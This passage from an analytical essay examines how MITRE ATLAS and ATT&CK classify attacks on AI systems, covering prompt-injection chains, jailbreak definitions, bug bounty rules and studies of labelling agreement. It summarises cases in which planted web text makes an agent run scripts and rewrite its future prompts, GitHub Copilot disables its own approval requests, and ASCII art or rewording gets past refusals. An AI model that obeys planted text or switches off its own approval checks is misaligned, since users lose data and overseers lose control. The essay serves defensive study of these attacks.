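Nassi, Schneier and Brodt applied their chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In the abstract, they report that at least 21 attacks had four or more stages, but in the introduction they put the number at 15. A recount of their table gives 22, of which 13 have four stages and nine have five. None has six or seven. The figure of 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

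They conclude that attacks have grown steadily longer. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. But three cases are a weak baseline for a trend, and the later rise, from 58% to 71%, could easily be chance in samples this small.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as privilege escalation. MITRE defines it as gaining higher-level permissions, such as those of an administrator. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt mean something looser, because a model has no user accounts in the usual sense. For them, a privilege is the model's willingness to do something it can do but has learned to refuse, and they also count the bypassing of other controls. On this definition, 33 of the 36 cases include the stage. Leaving it out changes the picture:

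| Number of stages | Cases, with privilege escalation | Cases, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

Without that stage, only nine cases reach four, and 14 consist of nothing but access and a result.

At least some of these entries should arguably be left out. In ten cases, the privilege escalation is an "instruction override", meaning that the planted text displaced the instructions the model was supposed to follow. An injection that doesn't do this has usually failed, so counting both the injection and the override counts one event twice. The label fits other cases well, as when GitHub Copilot turned off its own requests for approval and so gained a new permission. A fair total is therefore between nine and 22.

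Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers or security companies, and Nassi, Schneier and Brodt picked prominent ones. A worm that spreads through email attracts more attention than a chatbot that gives one bad answer, so a collection of well-known attacks will overrepresent long ones. The cases show that long attacks are possible against real products, including Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, but not what share of attacks are long.

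The best-known financial loss in the collection came from a short attack. In November 2024, someone talked Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, into transferring $47,000. Freysa was a public challenge in which people competed to do this, and the 482nd attempt succeeded. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt find only three stages in the attack, with no persistence or lateral movement. Freysa's operators expected such attempts, so the earlier failures gave them no new warning, but those failures fit the pattern of a one-step attack that succeeds through repetition.

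Nearly all the cases also involve applications with tools, memory or access to the web, so they provide little evidence about the attacks that critics had in mind. ArtPrompt, from February 2024, is an exception. It hides a forbidden word from a chatbot's safeguards by drawing it in keyboard characters. The paper divides the attack into three stages, but it is the one-step attack that the critics describe, because the same drawing both delivers the request and gets it past the refusal, and the harmful answer follows directly.

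### Steps in MITRE's case studies

The case studies in ATLAS record the order of events, which the matrix does not. MITRE's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* describes, in 18 steps and 17 techniques, how researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to take over OpenClaw, an AI agent. Hidden text on the page makes the agent run a malicious script without telling the user. The script then adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and the attacker can use these instructions to issue new commands.

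A second case concerns the same agent under its earlier name, ClawdBot. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly gained access to credentials, and MITRE's record of his work lists ten steps, each with a different technique.

These sequences are long, but their steps aren't necessarily separate hurdles. In its report on the OpenClaw cases, MITRE notes that a single injection can turn a model into a persistent implant under the attacker's control. The number of steps also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack and how much preparation she includes. She could record a jailbreak as one step, or as four if she lists finding a prompt online, opening an account, sending the message and reading the reply.

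Two cases about one product can't show whether attacks on agents generally have more steps than attacks on models alone. ATLAS has enough case studies for a proper comparison, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a new Knowledge Graph that lets users query the contents of ATLAS. Anyone making the comparison would need to use one rule for where a step begins and ends, and to separate the attacker's preparation from what happens inside the victim's system.

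The order of steps can be useful even without such a count. MITRE's team drew the flow of the OpenClaw attacks and found "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). If several routes into an agent lead through one action, such as editing the file that holds its standing instructions, protecting that file blocks them all. An analyst couldn't learn this from a matrix with the relevant cells coloured in, because it doesn't show which technique led to which. But the investigation covers a single product, and a chokepoint in OpenClaw may not exist in an assistant with a different design.

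Once an attacker can run his own code, the original form of ATT&CK fits well again. In several of the 36 promptware cases, the injection only served to start a program. In attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on Devin, a programming agent, that program was conventional malware, which then stayed on the machine and received commands in the usual way. A security team could have detected the malware's activity without knowing about prompt injection.

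### Building a later step

If a system has no later step where an attack can be stopped, its developers can sometimes add one. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt discuss a design called plan-then-execute. The software makes a complete list of actions from the user's request before the model sees any outside material, and allows only those actions.

In the manufacturer's case, the sales manager asked for a summary of her unread mail, so the plan would have been to read the mail and summarize it. The hidden instruction could still have affected the model, but the software would have blocked a search of the customer database because it wasn't in the plan. The design gives less protection when the request includes a risky action. If the manager had asked the assistant to answer the supplier's question about her orders, the plan would have included a database search and an outgoing email, and the planted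 text might have changed what the assistant looked up or put in the message.

Such a check restores much of the multiplication of probabilities that makes stages valuable. If a planted instruction fools the model half the time, and the software blocks 90% of the actions the attacker wants regardless of wording, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. A second model that screens the same text might perform as well on average in tests but add much less protection, because prompts that fool one model tend to fool others.

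Developers have concentrated on the earlier stages. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt found many defences against access and privilege escalation, but only three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. They found seven for the final stage, including running the agent's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what those actions can affect. They class sandboxing as true prevention, whereas most of the other defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. But sandboxing takes substantial resources to set up and restricts what the agent can do for its user, and they found that every method of outright prevention has a significant drawback of this kind.

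None of this helps against a pure jailbreak, where the harmful result is text. A developer can add a second stage by having another program check the answer before the user sees it. But the attacker can ask for the answer in code or in another language, so one message may still defeat both the model and the check.

### How often real attackers do this

Researchers' demonstrations show which attacks are possible, while incident records give some idea of how attackers have actually behaved. For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications, published in August, OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of AI security incidents and practitioners' opinions. The practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks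 by number of incidents.

OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to stop injections, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the published defences they tested. If the defences are that weak against determined attackers, they may have succeeded so far largely because few such attackers have tried to break them.

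The way people classify incidents could also hide some injections. If a planted email causes an assistant to leak a customer list, the person who records the incident may know about the leak but not the email, and would then file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is second on OWASP's list. This is another form of the critics' problem, because one event fits several categories and the total for each depends on which one the recorder picks. Nobody has published an estimate of how many injections are missed this way.

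The incident data are more useful for deciding where to put defences. Excessive Agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In a statement that OWASP published with the list, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model can do afterwards, which amounts to building a later stage.

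Even so, a high count for Excessive Agency isn't a count of multi-stage attacks, because OWASP's category covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous output as well as from manipulation. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong documents counts, even though nobody attacked it.

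## The objection that jailbreaks mix security with misuse

A jailbreak has an attacker, but the victim can be hard to identify. A chatbot user who gets instructions that the developer wanted to withhold hasn't broken into a computer, and he is also the developer's customer. Critics therefore object that ATLAS treats security and misuse as one problem. Security teams handle attacks on an AI system or its users, while the staff who write and enforce a product's rules usually handle misuse, where someone uses a working AI system to harm other people.

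### Three cases compared

In the first case, a stranger hides text in an email, and an assistant that reads the email sends him the user's mail. In the second, someone rewords a question to a public chatbot until it explains how to make a poison. In the third, a criminal asks a model for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. The model writes it without a jailbreak, as it would for anyone who wanted to protect private documents, and the criminal then uses it to hold a company's files to ransom.

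| Case | Attacker | Victim | Rule the attacker breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text leaks mail | A stranger | The assistant's user | The user's, since she never allowed him to read her mail |
| Jailbreak for poison instructions | The chatbot's user | Perhaps an outsider, later | The developer's, since the model should refuse |
| Malware without a jailbreak | The model's user | The company whose files he encrypts | The developer's terms of use, and the criminal law |

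A stranger who gets data he had no right to see has plainly intruded, just as if he had used a stolen password. It is less clear that a user intrudes when he jailbreaks a chatbot to get an answer it would otherwise refuse. He overcomes a defence, but he was entitled to send the chatbot messages and he takes nobody's data. The harm depends on what he does with the answer and whether he could have found it in a library.

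In the third case, the model worked as its developer intended. The crime takes place on the company's computers, and ATT&CK already has terms for it, so Anthropic could use ATT&CK to classify the activity of accounts it had banned. ATLAS would add little beyond the fact that the criminal had access to a model.

People also discover the three cases in different ways. A user whose mail leaks will probably complain, but a jailbreaker is unlikely to report the jailbreak, so the developer has to find it in the logs or wait for a researcher to report the same method. The malware request may look ordinary in the logs, and the first sign of trouble may be a ransom note at a company that has never used the model.

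### Where ATLAS puts jailbreaks and outside harm

ATLAS lists LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, and neither heading fits the poison case well. Defense Evasion covers hiding from AI-enabled security software, but the chatbot user wants to overcome a refusal by the chatbot itself.

The heading fits better when a separate program screens the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. A prompt that gets past a classifier has evaded an AI detector, much as an altered computer virus does.

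Privilege Escalation fits more awkwardly, because MITRE means permissions on a system or network, such as those of an account that can perform a specific function. On an ordinary computer, a permission is a setting, so the owner can look up which accounts have it. Once she removes it from an account, that account can't use it, whatever its user types.

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt stretch "privilege" to include a model's willingness to comply, which can't be looked up in a settings file. The jailbreak doesn't change the permissions on the user's account, and whatever the user gained may disappear when he opens a new conversation.

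An example in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* shows when the label "privilege escalation" is accurate. A user tells a model to act as a Linux terminal and list the contents of a restricted folder. If the model has no access to any files, it may invent a plausible list, and the user gains nothing. If the developer has connected it to a company's server, it may run the command and show the user the real folder. Only the second result is privilege escalation in MITRE's sense, even though the prompt is the same. An analyst therefore has to know what the model could access, as well as what the user wrote, to choose the right column of the matrix.

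The borrowed terms can also refer to attacks on two different victims. Anthropic lists privilege escalation, lateral movement and defence evasion among the hacking tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. There the terms describe what a user might do to somebody else's network with the model's help, whereas in ATLAS they describe what an attacker does to the AI system. If a user jailbreaks Fable 5 to get a program that takes over administrator accounts, a record of the incident could list privilege escalation twice, once against the model and once against a future victim. A total that included both would be hard to interpret.

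ATLAS includes a technique for harm to outsiders, External Harms, under the Impact tactic. It covers damage beyond the AI system itself, whether to an organisation, its users or the public, so an analyst can use it to record a poisoning that follows from a jailbreak. But MITRE defines Impact as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy "your AI systems and data", and the poison and malware cases may leave the developer's systems and data untouched. External Harms also differs from an ordinary technique because it describes a result rather than the attacker's method.

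### Willison's distinction

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in March 2024 that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He distinguishes the two by what the attacker is trying to defeat, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model. By Willison's definition, an attack isn't prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

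The distinction wasn't obvious even to specialists. Learn Prompting describes an online discussion in which Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text, and Pliny the Prompter, another well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was prompt injection. The article's writer changed his mind about the terms after reading the exchange, in which Willison explained the difference.

The practical argument for two terms is that the defences differ. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* warns that most organisations defend against both in the same way, although prompt injection exploits how an application handles outside data and jailbreaking targets the model's safety training. In the mail case, training the assistant to refuse dangerous requests won't help, because forwarding an email is harmless and the assistant should do it whenever its user asks. The request was wrong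 only because it came from a stranger, whereas instructions for making a poison are a problem whoever asks for them.

However, Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking doesn't exactly match the one between security and misuse. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and give him a 90% discount. This is prompt injection, because the customer added untrusted text to the shop's trusted prompt, and the shop loses money. But the attacker is the chatbot's own user, as in a jailbreak.

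Checking whether trusted and untrusted text were joined doesn't settle the poison case either. Most public chatbots put the developer's standing instructions before the user's text, so nearly every chatbot jailbreak also joins trusted and untrusted text. An analyst then has to decide whether the user defeated the developer's instructions or the model's training. If both were meant to make the model refuse, the analyst may not be able to tell from the log which one failed.

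### What bug bounties pay for

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude jailbreaks from their main public bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report flaws. Supporters of the objection can cite this as evidence that the companies see jailbreaks as a different problem, but the companies' reasons only partly support that view.

Google opened its current AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google encourages researchers to report them through the feedback tools in its products. But *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* says that qualifying bugs include an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, and another that makes Google Home unlock a door. Both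 reports can be right if Google pays for what an injection achieves, not for a model obeying planted text. On that reading, Google would reward the email injection but not the poison case.

Google explained its reasons after the first year of an earlier programme. By then it had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six had led to a mitigation, similar to the rate for its other products. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

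- They usually affect only the user's own session, so it is hard to judge what harm they do to users.
- Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same one.
- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and preventing them all may not be feasible.

Only the first of these separates misuse from security. The other two are about the difficulty of running a reward scheme, and they also apply to prompt injection, since an attacker can reword a planted instruction as easily as a jailbreak. Brown and Jaycox also describe a problem with both kinds of report. When Google's staff can't reproduce a result, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts.

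OpenAI handles the same uncertainty by requiring a minimum success rate. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety and abuse problems alongside its existing one for security flaws. The new programme covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold reduces doubtful reports but also excludes serious attacks. An injection that works 20% of the time does not qualify, although an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people could expect about 200 successes.

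Jailbreaks are outside this programme too. OpenAI runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm, and in July it turned the biology campaign into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all of the programme's biosafety questions, to $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that since November a critical security flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned up to $30,000 before bonuses, or $100,000 if it is exceptional. OpenAI seems to consider the worst jailbreaks about as important as serious security flaws, even though it handles them separately.

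Anthropic divides reports in a similar way. Under the May 2026 policy for its public programme, it accepts reports of vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and asks researchers to send jailbreaks and harmful outputs to a different email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Since the summer, researchers have also been able to use a separate channel to submit jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.

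The Model Safety programme sends technical flaws back to the security team and lists privilege escalation attacks among them. A researcher who used ATLAS's columns to choose between the two programmes might therefore send a jailbreak to the wrong one.

Bounty rules are still weak evidence about what belongs in an attack matrix. Anthropic's public programme also excludes phishing, denial-of-service attacks, physical break-ins and compromises by insiders. These are all security problems, but a company may not want strangers trying them on its staff and servers, or may have no simple fix for them. ATT&CK includes phishing even though many bounty programmes don't pay for it, so ATLAS can include jailbreaks even if bounty programmes exclude them.

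### Why one input can belong to both

The strongest argument for keeping injections and jailbreaks in one matrix is that attackers combine them. For instance, an attacker can add a jailbreak to a planted email so that the assistant won't refuse to send out a password. This attack has an innocent victim and also defeats the model's safety training. If two teams kept separate lists, each list would cover only half of the attack.

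A jailbreak by the user can also harm the system's owner. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant can issue refunds but has instructions to refuse them after checkout. A former guest persuades it that he is a manager testing the system, and it sends him £400. Privilege Escalation is a fair description of this attack, because the guest has gained the use of a permission that the hotel never gave him. The hotel is as clearly a victim as if he had logged in with a manager's password.

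Connecting a model to tools can therefore turn a misuse problem into a security problem, even if the prompt stays the same. If MITRE had left jailbreaks out of ATLAS while chatbots only produced text, it would have had to add them once companies gave models access to mailboxes and payment systems.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) go further than ATLAS and set out to classify all of AI security and AI safety together. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and damage to their integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. They argue that attackers often link the two, for instance by using one prompt injection to get past content filters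 and steal private training data.

Cisco's framework has two parts. The first lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, arranged much as in ATT&CK. The second lists 25 categories of harmful content. A reader could classify the leaked mail under the first part and the poison instructions under both, since the user used a technique and the model produced harmful content. The malware case involves no attack on the model, so only the content list could cover it.

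This arrangement avoids some of the awkwardness in ATLAS because it labels the method and the output separately, so nobody has to describe the poison recipe as a permission. It also shows that a framework can cover both security and safety without putting them in a single list. Chang and colleagues put jailbreak prevention under runtime security and output filtering under content safety, which keeps stopping the attack separate from judging the answer.

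They object that ATLAS doesn't cover content safety, and their table comparing frameworks gives it a "Yes" for AI security but a "No" for content safety. The objection is largely fair, because ATLAS uses the same label, LLM Jailbreak, whether the model produced an insult or instructions for a weapon, and its External Harms entry is too broad to fill the gap. But a flat "No" doesn't account for these two entries, and the same table gives NIST's taxonomy a "Partial".

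The other ratings also call for caution. Chang and colleagues rate their own framework "Yes" in all seven rows and ATLAS "No" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added entries on both in 2025. Whether ATLAS needs 25 content categories depends on its readers. A security analyst at a bank may rarely need to distinguish kinds of harmful text, but moderators of a public chatbot do so every day.

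### Who responds, and with what

The label affects which team deals with a report. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort reports together and may pass them between the two programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one still reaches the right people. A hotel or a manufacturer may have no safety team, and if its security analysts think jailbreaks are somebody else's job, nobody will investigate the £400 refund. Including the technique in a matrix that the analysts already read helps such a company.

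The label also affects what counts as an incident. Reading someone's mail without permission is a breach even if every message is trivial. Developers instead judge jailbreaks by how much they add to what the user could already do. In its first bounty rules for generative AI, Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks applies the same idea. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and combines four scores:

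- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would do the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

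People can disagree about such judgements even when they can see the outputs. In a dispute over an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model hadn't produced some of the researcher's examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek. The company therefore saw no meaningful help for an attacker. An analyst using ATLAS could still have recorded the examples that did come from the model as jailbreaks if the model should have refused, because ATLAS's jailbreak technique doesn't depend on whether the answer was useful.

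A much larger dispute followed the release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June. These barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

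Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and regarded the case as a minor jailbreak involving routine defensive work. The government had treated it as a national security matter. Both sides agreed that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards but disagreed about how much that mattered, so a technique number couldn't have resolved the dispute. Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

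The remedies also differ. For the leaked mail, the developer can change the code so that the assistant can't send anything while it reads a stranger's message. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish more generally between a security flaw, which needs a fix, and a risk of abuse, which often comes with a useful feature that the company should protect without switching it off.

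The malware case may call for a change of policy. Anthropic notes that a legitimate security test differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation, and a developer can seldom confirm either from a prompt. The developer can restrict some tasks to customers whose identity it has checked, or ban an account once it learns what the user did. A ban can also stop a persistent jailbreaker, at least until they open another account. But a ban would be the wrong response to the leaked mail, because the account that sent the messages belongs to the victim.

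Even when separate teams choose the remedies, they need to compare results. Claude Opus 5's hacking safeguard seems to have come with a rise in successful prompt injections. A misuse team that checked only whether the safeguard blocked harmful requests would have missed that rise, and a security team might have blamed it on better attackers.

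## Whether analysts agree on the labels and whether the labels track danger

A misuse team and a security team can compare results only if both give the same event the same label. In a survey of 18 practitioners for *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), ten said matching observed behaviour to standard techniques was a recurring challenge. Studies of agreement on ATT&CK labels have found very different results depending on who did the labelling and what material they worked from.

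### How three security products labelled the same threats

Endpoint detection products raise an alert when activity on a company's computers matches a rule. The people who write the rules usually tag each one by hand with ATT&CK techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the tags on the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic.

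They searched the rules for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a criminal group or a CVE, and found 37 that appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products had a technique in common. The techniques matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, 37 of 296 technique labels (12.5%) matched. For the nine threats that appeared in all three products' rules, four of 141 labels matched across all three.

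These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because one named threat can cover many different activities. For example, Splunk labelled its rules for the criminal group FIN7 with nine techniques, Elastic used three and Carbon Black used two, with no overlap. But the vendors may have written rules for different parts of the group's activity. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also looked for rules that detect the same behaviour.

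One such pair concerns nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic and Splunk both raise an alert when someone runs it with certain options, and their rules differ by only one option. Elastic labels the behaviour Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, while Splunk labels it Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. The same log line would lead an analyst using Elastic to think an intruder was controlling the machine, and an analyst using Splunk to think the intruder was stealing data from it.

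Both labels are reasonable readings of MITRE's definitions. So are the differing labels for a command linked to Meterpreter, a tool for controlling a hacked computer. The command would set off rules in all three products, but Elastic and Carbon Black label it Access Token Manipulation, whereas Splunk gives it two other techniques. Even a single vendor can be inconsistent. Carbon Black has two rules for the NotPetya malware, and anything that triggers the narrower rule also triggers the wider one, but only the wider one has the label for stealing passwords.

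When Virkud and colleagues told MITRE about their results, one staff member replied that the inconsistency might not be a problem and could even be good. The researchers accept that experienced analysts who use the labels to explain an alert can tolerate it, but they worry more about companies that count labels. A firm that assesses cyber risk told them that some of its customers take 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean that they are "90% secure".

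### Better agreement under shared rules

Agreement is much higher when trained people label written reports under shared rules. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the cases where two people would agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

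*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a κ of 0.76 for annotators who marked techniques sentence by sentence in attack reports. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports 0.68 across 114 techniques, after a six-phase procedure in which annotators cross-checked one another's labels. Both values conventionally count as substantial agreement.

The disputes in *CTI2TTP* suggest why written rules help. Some sentences made the attacker's goal clear but not the method. If a report says only that the intruder took the files out of the network, one annotator might choose the most likely exfiltration technique and another might choose none, without either misreading the sentence. The project covered such cases in its guidelines and used them to train annotators.

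Untrained people working from raw traces do far worse. *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025) describes exercises in which 44 computer science students, in three groups, reconstructed attacks from the evidence left on computers. They recognised about 80% of what the attacker had done but assigned the wrong technique to about two-thirds of it. For one short command that lists network drives, 61.5% of them chose Network Share Discovery, while others chose at least six different techniques.

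The students had less experience than the annotators and a harder task. In a written report, someone has already worked out how the events fit together, whereas a command in a log may have several explanations. The vendors' rule writers are professionals, but they too had to label a command before knowing who would run it or why. These results therefore don't conflict. Analysts using ATT&CK can agree well, but much of that agreement comes from training, in-house rules and knowing what happened before and after the action they are labelling.

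Savchenko's group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg has since begun recruiting practitioners for a larger study. In *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice*, the group tells volunteers that there are no strictly correct answers, because it regards variation in labelling as part of how people use ATT&CK.

### The missing test of ATLAS

No published study appears to have measured how often two analysts choose the same ATLAS technique for the same incident. This is a serious gap in the case for ATLAS, because companies have adopted it largely to get shared labels.

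The closest evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that uses its own categories. Two coders independently listed attacks and assigned each one a main class. They agreed on the class for 79% of the attacks that both had listed and classified (κ = 0.75). But one coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries were on both lists. They chose the same class for about 125 attacks, or 34% of the 367.

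Some of these mismatches arose because one coder split an attack that the other had kept whole. Analysts who divide an attack into steps for an ATLAS case study would face the same difficulty. A high κ for the matched entries would not show that they agreed on what to label.

Two other projects measured consistency, but neither tested whether analysts choose the same MITRE ATLAS techniques. *SoK* (2026) describes PIAtlas, a collection of prompt injections sorted into 34 techniques, which is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS. One author relabelled 300 records without seeing the existing labels. Most individual techniques matched, but the full set of techniques was identical for only 56% of the records. The project had no second human annotator, so it couldn't measure agreement between people. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) builds on MITRE ATLAS. Its two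 assessors gave identical scores in 60% of 30 cases, but they were scoring the strength of defences, not choosing techniques.

A small study could test agreement directly by giving 20 security analysts the same ten incidents, some as finished reports and some as raw conversation logs, and comparing the techniques and tactics they assign separately. Analysts might agree well on techniques, since few would miss that an email with hidden instructions is an indirect prompt injection. They would probably agree less on tactics, especially for jailbreaks, which ATLAS lists under two tactics.

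ATLAS may also share a problem that ATT&CK has from using several matrices. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) points out that two of ATT&CK's matrices each have a technique with the same name for rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. A third technique, for tampering with a computer's firmware, overlaps with both, so different analysts could label the same rootkit with any combination of the three. MITRE's two entries for prompt injection could lead to similar inconsistencies.

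### Techniques that look like ordinary work

Even if analysts agreed perfectly on a label, that wouldn't show that an attack had happened. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its visible traces don't reveal whether the person meant harm. One example is System Network Configuration Discovery, which an intruder uses when he runs ipconfig. Two analysts would probably both label the command correctly, but neither could tell from it whether an intruder or a technician had typed it.

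Staff at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommend looking at three kinds of context. An analyst can check which attackers are targeting her industry, examine the event itself (who acted, with what permissions, at what hour and on which machine), or look at the techniques that came just before or after it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* applies the last of these to Archive Collected Data. The Center mapped what happened around this technique in well-known breaches and found that exfiltration often followed immediately. Employees compress files all the time, but if the clerk's account packs several hundred customer files one evening and then uploads them to an unfamiliar storage service, the two events together are much more suspicious than either alone. Most of the detection rules the Center developed this way combine just two techniques.

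The same difficulty arises with the manufacturer's assistant. Its job includes reading email, searching the customer database and sending messages, and the theft of the customer list consists of these same actions. A rule could flag the assistant whenever it reads mail from outside and then sends customer data to a new address. That would flag the stranger's theft, but also the sales manager's request to answer a new customer's question about an order.

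An analyst has to know where a suspected injection came from and what the assistant did next, because the text alone can be misleading. Few honest emails order an assistant to ignore its user, but a security newsletter might quote such an order as a warning.

Agreement on labels also doesn't show how much of a technique a company can detect. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) gives the example of an intruder who schedules a task so that Windows runs his program at a chosen time. He can do this through PowerShell, a command-line program, an XML file or a direct change to the Windows registry, and each leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer would record the coverage as 2/8. On an ordinary coverage map, this company might have the same green cell as one that detects all eight.

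The detections can also differ in quality. Virkud and colleagues found that Splunk's rules covered 52% of ATT&CK's techniques and Elastic's covered 48%. When they counted only rules that the vendors rated as high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic.

Feffer's fraction would be harder to calculate for prompt injection. Windows offers a limited number of ways to create a scheduled task, so researchers can list most of them. The manufacturer could list the routes by which outside text reaches its assistant, such as emails, attachments, web pages and calendar entries, but it couldn't list every possible wording. It would therefore need both the fraction of routes it has tested and a success rate for each.

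### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest test of whether ATT&CK labels track danger. It examines the 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and classified with ATT&CK. The attackers used a model rather than attacking one, so the study is relevant to ATLAS only because ATLAS shares ATT&CK's format.

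For each account, the company's staff summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, all of which fit into the matrix. The median account used 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that an account can score highly even if one is missing, for example when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. The score therefore measures how much an account should concern defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

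The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with this score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in risk. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to their skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply techniques that its user could not carry out alone.

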